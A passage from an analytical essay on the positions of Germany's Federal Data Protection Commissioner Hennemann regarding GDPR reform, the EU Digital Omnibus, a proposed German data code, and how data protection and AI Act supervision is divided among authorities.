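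The exemption would help different organisations than Article 88bis. Meta would gain nothing for its large-scale training, while a sports club or a small software company could avoid most of the paperwork. But small companies can do risky things. If size alone were enough for the exemption, the arrhythmia start-up would qualify, and thousands of heart patients would lose the GDPR's protection. An exemption that depended only on risk would solve this problem, but someone would have to assess the risk, which would bring back part of the uncertainty.

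### What Hennemann supports

In his reported statements from October, Hennemann welcomed the debate on the Omnibus but did not endorse its article on AI or any of the other texts. He spoke two weeks before the Council adopted its version. His graded duties resemble the low-risk part of Wendehorst's exemption, but he linked them to how much data an activity uses and how sensitive the area is, and beck-aktuell does not report him asking for special treatment for small companies.

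His most specific demand is that the law should say which training is wanted and which is not. Article 88bis fits this demand rather badly, because it permits training in general terms and leaves individual cases to the balancing test. A list of conditions like the consumer federation's would come closer to what he asked for, though he might well choose more lenient conditions. He has yet to say whether developers may keep sensitive data that they cannot remove, whether people should have to give reasons when they object, or whether children's data should require consent.

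He will rarely be able to decide these questions himself, because the Irish authority is responsible for Meta and the German states supervise most private companies. He can influence the answers by advising the Bundestag and by representing the German authorities on the EDPB.

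## Simplifying EU digital law and its supervision

Hennemann argued for reform well before the Omnibus, beginning with foreign policy. In June 2022, he and Specht-Riemenschneider called for "Datenrealpolitik", a realpolitik for data, in an op-ed for the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background. Dachwitz recalls in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt* that they described efficient and resilient global data ecosystems as a question for the future of the free world. Hennemann developed the idea that November in his own paper, *Datenrealpolitik* (2022).

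### A realpolitik for data

In the paper, Hennemann treats data as a factor of production over which states compete. The same data often matter in several fields. Maps that guide drivers, for example, can also guide an army. He therefore wants governments to consider these fields together when they decide which data to share and with whom. He warns that if the EU makes transfers almost impossible even to liberal democracies, its rules will lose their appeal abroad and other models will emerge. He thinks the EU might have to adapt its own protection standards in the medium term. But he would also consider a blacklist of countries to which the EU cuts data flows, so he does not simply want fewer restrictions.

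He also wants politicians to admit that every aim of data law involves trade-offs. Those who want better research data, he argues, have to ask whether researchers can get it if people must consent to narrowly defined purposes, and making compliance more expensive may benefit large companies. He applies the same reasoning to people who stress individual choice, since someone who uploads photos to an app from an authoritarian state may reveal information about other people, and the images might help to train autonomous weapons. These points are plausible, but he gives no figures, so we can't judge from them how much protection would be worth giving up for how much research.

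In 2022 Hennemann thought GDPR reform "simply unrealistic", because nobody seemed to want to reopen the subject. He expected quieter changes instead, through EDPB guidelines or new laws such as that on the European Health Data Space. This proved too pessimistic, since the Commission proposed amending the GDPR three years later. By then he had turned to what Germany could do on its own.

### What a national data code could change

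In November 2024 Hennemann suggested to the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany combine its digital statutes in a single data code. A month later he took up the idea in an op-ed, "Ein Datengesetzbuch für alles" ("A data code for everything"). The CDU/CSU and SPD then included a data code in their coalition agreement, and on 15 April 2025 he and Wendehorst published their first thoughts on the plan. Hennemann's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2025) lists both texts.

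DFN (2025), the German research network, summarises the paper with Wendehorst in its legal newsletter. The two professors see two options. Germany could simply collect existing and future statutes in one book, or it could attempt a systematic codification, which would be more ambitious. They sketch five parts:

1. A general part with definitions, data formats and rules on which country's law applies.
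2. Private law, above all contracts about data.
3. Access to data, data localisation and foreign trade in data.
4. Rules for particular sectors, such as health, mobility and research.
5. Enforcement by authorities and through private lawsuits.

Germany cannot rewrite the GDPR, the Data Act, the DGA or the AI Act, because they are EU regulations. In his *Stellungnahme* (2024), the written opinion for the committee, Hennemann notes that EU law also generally prevents member states from repeating a regulation's provisions in national law, though this depends on the individual case. He adds that when a German statute borrows an unclear phrase from the DGA, lawyers have to interpret it twice. Companies using the new code would therefore still have to consult the EU regulations.

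The code could do more in areas that the EU has left open. Germany decides which authorities enforce the regulations and sets the fines for many breaches. It could also write rules on standard terms in data contracts with consumers, because the Data Act's provision on unfair terms covers only contracts between businesses. Hennemann has wanted such rules since 2022. He and Wendehorst also mention incentives for donating data and rules on the state's access to data in a war or civil emergency, where German law is patchy and partly outdated.

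For the start-up with the arrhythmia detector, the code might make it easier to find the responsible authority and to draft a contract with patients. It could not settle whether the Data Act gives a hospital a legal basis for passing on recordings, and that uncertainty costs the start-up more. Hennemann concedes more generally that national lawmakers can do only so much about EU laws that fit together badly.

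The internet industry association eco nevertheless welcomes the plan in its *Leitlinien für ein deutsches Datengesetzbuch* (2025) and complains that overlapping laws discourage the use of data. In her talk *Eine deutsche Datengesetzgebung der Zukunft* (2025), Specht-Riemenschneider, then Federal Commissioner, described a more fundamental problem: data protection law fails to secure people's control over their data, and data economy law fails to make data more usable, in both cases because the law does too little against market failures. If she is right, combining the rules in one statute book will not help much, because it will not give manufacturers a reason to share their data.

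### The two Omnibus laws

At EU level, lawmakers can change the regulations themselves. The Commission presented its digital package on 19 November 2025, and the same month Hennemann and the law professor Jürgen Kühling published a call in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) for slimmer EU law. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the package contains two regulations on existing digital law, one that amends only the AI Act and another that covers the data laws. The two regulations have since progressed at very different speeds.

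The AI Omnibus is already in force and mainly postpones the high-risk duties. The Commission justified the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into criteria that engineers can test. This is a reasonable ground for the delay, but postponing the duties does not simplify the law. When they start, companies will still have to assess risks under both the AI Act and the GDPR, and the new ban on "nudification" apps adds another rule.

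The Data Omnibus is more ambitious but still only a proposal. Its official title, quoted in the German cooperative banks' association's *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission vom 19. November 2025*, lists seven laws to amend, including the GDPR, the Data Act and the directive behind cookie banners. It also lists four to repeal: the DGA, the Open Data Directive on public-sector information, the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, and a regulation on how online platforms treat their business customers.

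Most of what is worth keeping from the first three of these would move into the Data Act. The Commission's version would also make registration voluntary for data intermediaries and no longer require them to put their services into a separate legal entity. Data altruism organisations would have fewer reporting duties. The changes to the GDPR include a narrower definition of personal data, the rules on AI training, and a duty to report data breaches to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

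The *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026), in which the business school Frankfurt School comments on the individual provisions, calls the merger sensible in principle because the present system is unclear. The merger also fits Hennemann's 2024 analysis. He described the Data Act and the DGA as a conceptual unit and complained that the EU had regulated intermediaries almost entirely by giving them extra duties. At the time, more than a year after the DGA began to apply, only ten intermediaries had notified an authority in the EU.

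But the merger addresses only part of his criticism. Fewer duties lower an intermediary's costs but give nobody a new reason to use it. Moving the DGA's text into the Data Act also doesn't settle how either fits with the GDPR. The start-up would have to read three EU laws instead of four, and would still have to persuade patients one at a time.

### How far he supports them

Hennemann's support is clearest for the Omnibus package as a whole. Dachwitz reports in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt* that he welcomed it in the FAZ, while data protection authorities, researchers and civil society groups criticised it as an assault on the AI Act and the GDPR. His 2026 article on the Omnibus with Gebehenne and Siebler, in the journal EuDIR, is about data law. As Federal Commissioner, he has been a little more careful. *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders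 lasch, sondern ausgewogen* reports that at his first press conference he expressed "great understanding" for reforming the GDPR after ten years and said it must become easier to understand and apply. He also welcomed the debate about the data code but, as with the Omnibus, this does not yet amount to support for a particular text.

Hennemann has no reported position on the AI Omnibus alone. His 2024 opinion comes closest, as it answers the committee's question about what the government should do to make the DGA, the AI Act and the Data Act work well for German business. He wrote that the government should press for better coordination of the EU's laws, including the GDPR, and look closely at whether duplicate duties and standards are necessary. He also asked whether companies could have relief "without a significant reduction" in the level of protection.

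This test is useful, and fairly strict if he means it. Combining two incident reports into one form would pass easily, since nobody would lose any protection. Changing the definition of personal data is much harder to defend by this test, because the definition determines whether people have any rights under the GDPR.

### The objection that rights shrink and the law stays complicated

The law professor Herwig Hofmann uses this definition as the main example in Verfassungsblog's *This Is Not Simplification* (2026). He agrees that EU digital law, with well over 120 legislative acts, is too complex, but he thinks the Omnibus limits rights and makes the law more complex.

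Suppose a hospital replaces the names on its heart recordings with codes, keeps the key and sends the recordings to the start-up. Under the Commission's proposal, the recordings would be personal data for the start-up only if the start-up itself, and not just the hospital, is reasonably likely to be able to identify the patients. Hofmann objects that whether data are personal would then depend on who holds them, what technology the holder has and even what the holder intends, and that this could change over time. A patient who wants to see their data may not know whether the GDPR still applies to the start-up's copy. The Commission could also set further criteria in implementing acts, which would add another layer of rules.

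Hofmann's second objection is to the procedure. EU law permits limits on fundamental rights only if they are proportionate, so lawmakers have to compare alternatives. The Commission did not assess the impact of these changes, saying there were no real policy options to compare. Hofmann replies that it could at least have compared the changes with leaving the law as it is.

The procedural complaint seems to me the stronger of the two, because a proposal that affects so many people's rights should have an assessment whether or not it is a good idea.

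Some of the uncertainty about definitions already exists under the GDPR. Lawyers have to ask which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use, and they disagree about whose means count. The Council has since taken up the issue in its own article on pseudonymised data, so Hofmann's criticism of the Commission's wording may not apply to the final law.

In his reported statements, Hennemann has not answered this objection. His earlier writing suggests that he also sees a problem with the definition of personal data but would solve it differently. In 2022 he warned that declaring everything personal data subjects a large part of human interaction to legal rules. In 2024 he called the line between personal and non-personal data extremely difficult to draw in practice. Both remarks are reasons to want a clearer definition, but that definition could be broad or narrow. To pass his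 own test, he would have to explain why patients lose nothing significant when their coded recordings fall outside the GDPR.

### His 2024 opinion on supervision

Simpler rules are of limited use if several authorities interpret them differently, a problem Hennemann has paid close attention to. His 2024 opinion dealt with a German bill to implement the DGA, which was more than a year late. The Commission had already opened infringement proceedings against Germany and 17 other member states. The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for data intermediaries and data altruism organisations, and the Federal Statistical Office for protected public-sector data.

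Hennemann called this choice expedient and argued against using the data protection authorities instead. He wrote that the DGA's rules for intermediaries mainly govern market access and also cover non-personal data. Giving the task to the data protection authorities would have risked splitting supervision within Germany. He also pointed out that the DGA does not require the complete independence from government that data protection authorities have. He had made a similar case in 2022, although he then preferred the Federal Cartel Office for the data economy.

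Otherwise he considered the bill solid but minimal. It offered no incentives to donate data and provided for only six posts at the Bundesnetzagentur for the new tasks. It also did not specify how the agency would work with the data protection authorities, which would remain responsible for breaches of the GDPR. If an intermediary misused patients' recordings, the agency and these authorities might both have to investigate.

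He thought some of the fines made little sense. An intermediary that failed to name a legal representative risked up to €500,000, while one that operated without notifying the authority risked only €50,000. He proposed swapping the two amounts. He also suggested treating non-profit data altruism organisations more leniently than commercial intermediaries, and evaluating the law after five years.

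The bill never passed, because the governing coalition had collapsed a few days before he submitted his opinion. He had regretted that it was not combined with the German law implementing the Data Act, but the next government also kept the two separate. It introduced the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854* (2025) for the Data Act on 1 December. The digital ministry's new draft for the DGA, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über europäische Daten-Governance* (2025), dates from the following day, although the Commission had already proposed to repeal the DGA.

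### Moving company supervision to his office

The federal government wants to transfer data protection supervision of companies from the states to the Federal Commissioner. At his October press conference, Hennemann called this "zweckmäßig" (expedient), the word he had used for the Bundesnetzagentur two years earlier. *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* reports that he would expect a corresponding increase in staff. Specht-Riemenschneider had also supported the transfer.

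His two positions are compatible, because in both he wants fewer authorities to deal with the same kind of business. A single data protection authority for companies would weaken one of his earlier arguments against giving data protection authorities more tasks, which was that there are so many of them. His other argument, that the DGA is largely market regulation, would still be a reason to prefer the Bundesnetzagentur.

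The states and their data protection authorities reject the transfer and would rather improve cooperation within the federal structure. Their position has some merit, since a small company may find it easier to get advice from a nearby authority, and several authorities are less likely than one to make the same mistake everywhere. But two competitors in different states can receive different answers about the same AI training, which is hard to justify when the GDPR is supposed to apply uniformly across Europe. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, because Hennemann's office would gain powers and staff that the state authorities would lose.

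The transfer would give Hennemann a much larger role in AI. His office would normally supervise a German company that scraped a health forum to train a model. Supervision within Germany would still be divided in some cases. If a state university hospital sent recordings to the arrhythmia start-up, the state authority would supervise the hospital and Hennemann would supervise the start-up.

### Who enforces the AI Act in Germany

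Even then, enforcing the AI Act would mainly be the Bundesnetzagentur's job, not his, apart from general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises. Under Article 74, the authorities that already supervise regulated products also supervise the AI in them by default, so the medical device authorities would be responsible for the arrhythmia detector. Financial supervisors are normally responsible for high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services.

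Hennemann's office could have had a larger role in the most sensitive areas. The Act lets member states choose either data protection authorities or other bodies with comparable independence to supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and the courts. In its draft implementing law, the German government chose an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur.

His supervision of federal bodies already covers personal data that they process with AI. If the Federal Police wanted to use facial recognition, for example, he could examine whether data protection law allowed it, while the authority enforcing the AI Act would check the system itself. Article 77 also lets public authorities that protect fundamental rights, which can include data protection authorities, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. Providers do not have to produce most of that documentation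 until December 2027, so for now his influence on AI comes almost entirely from data protection law.
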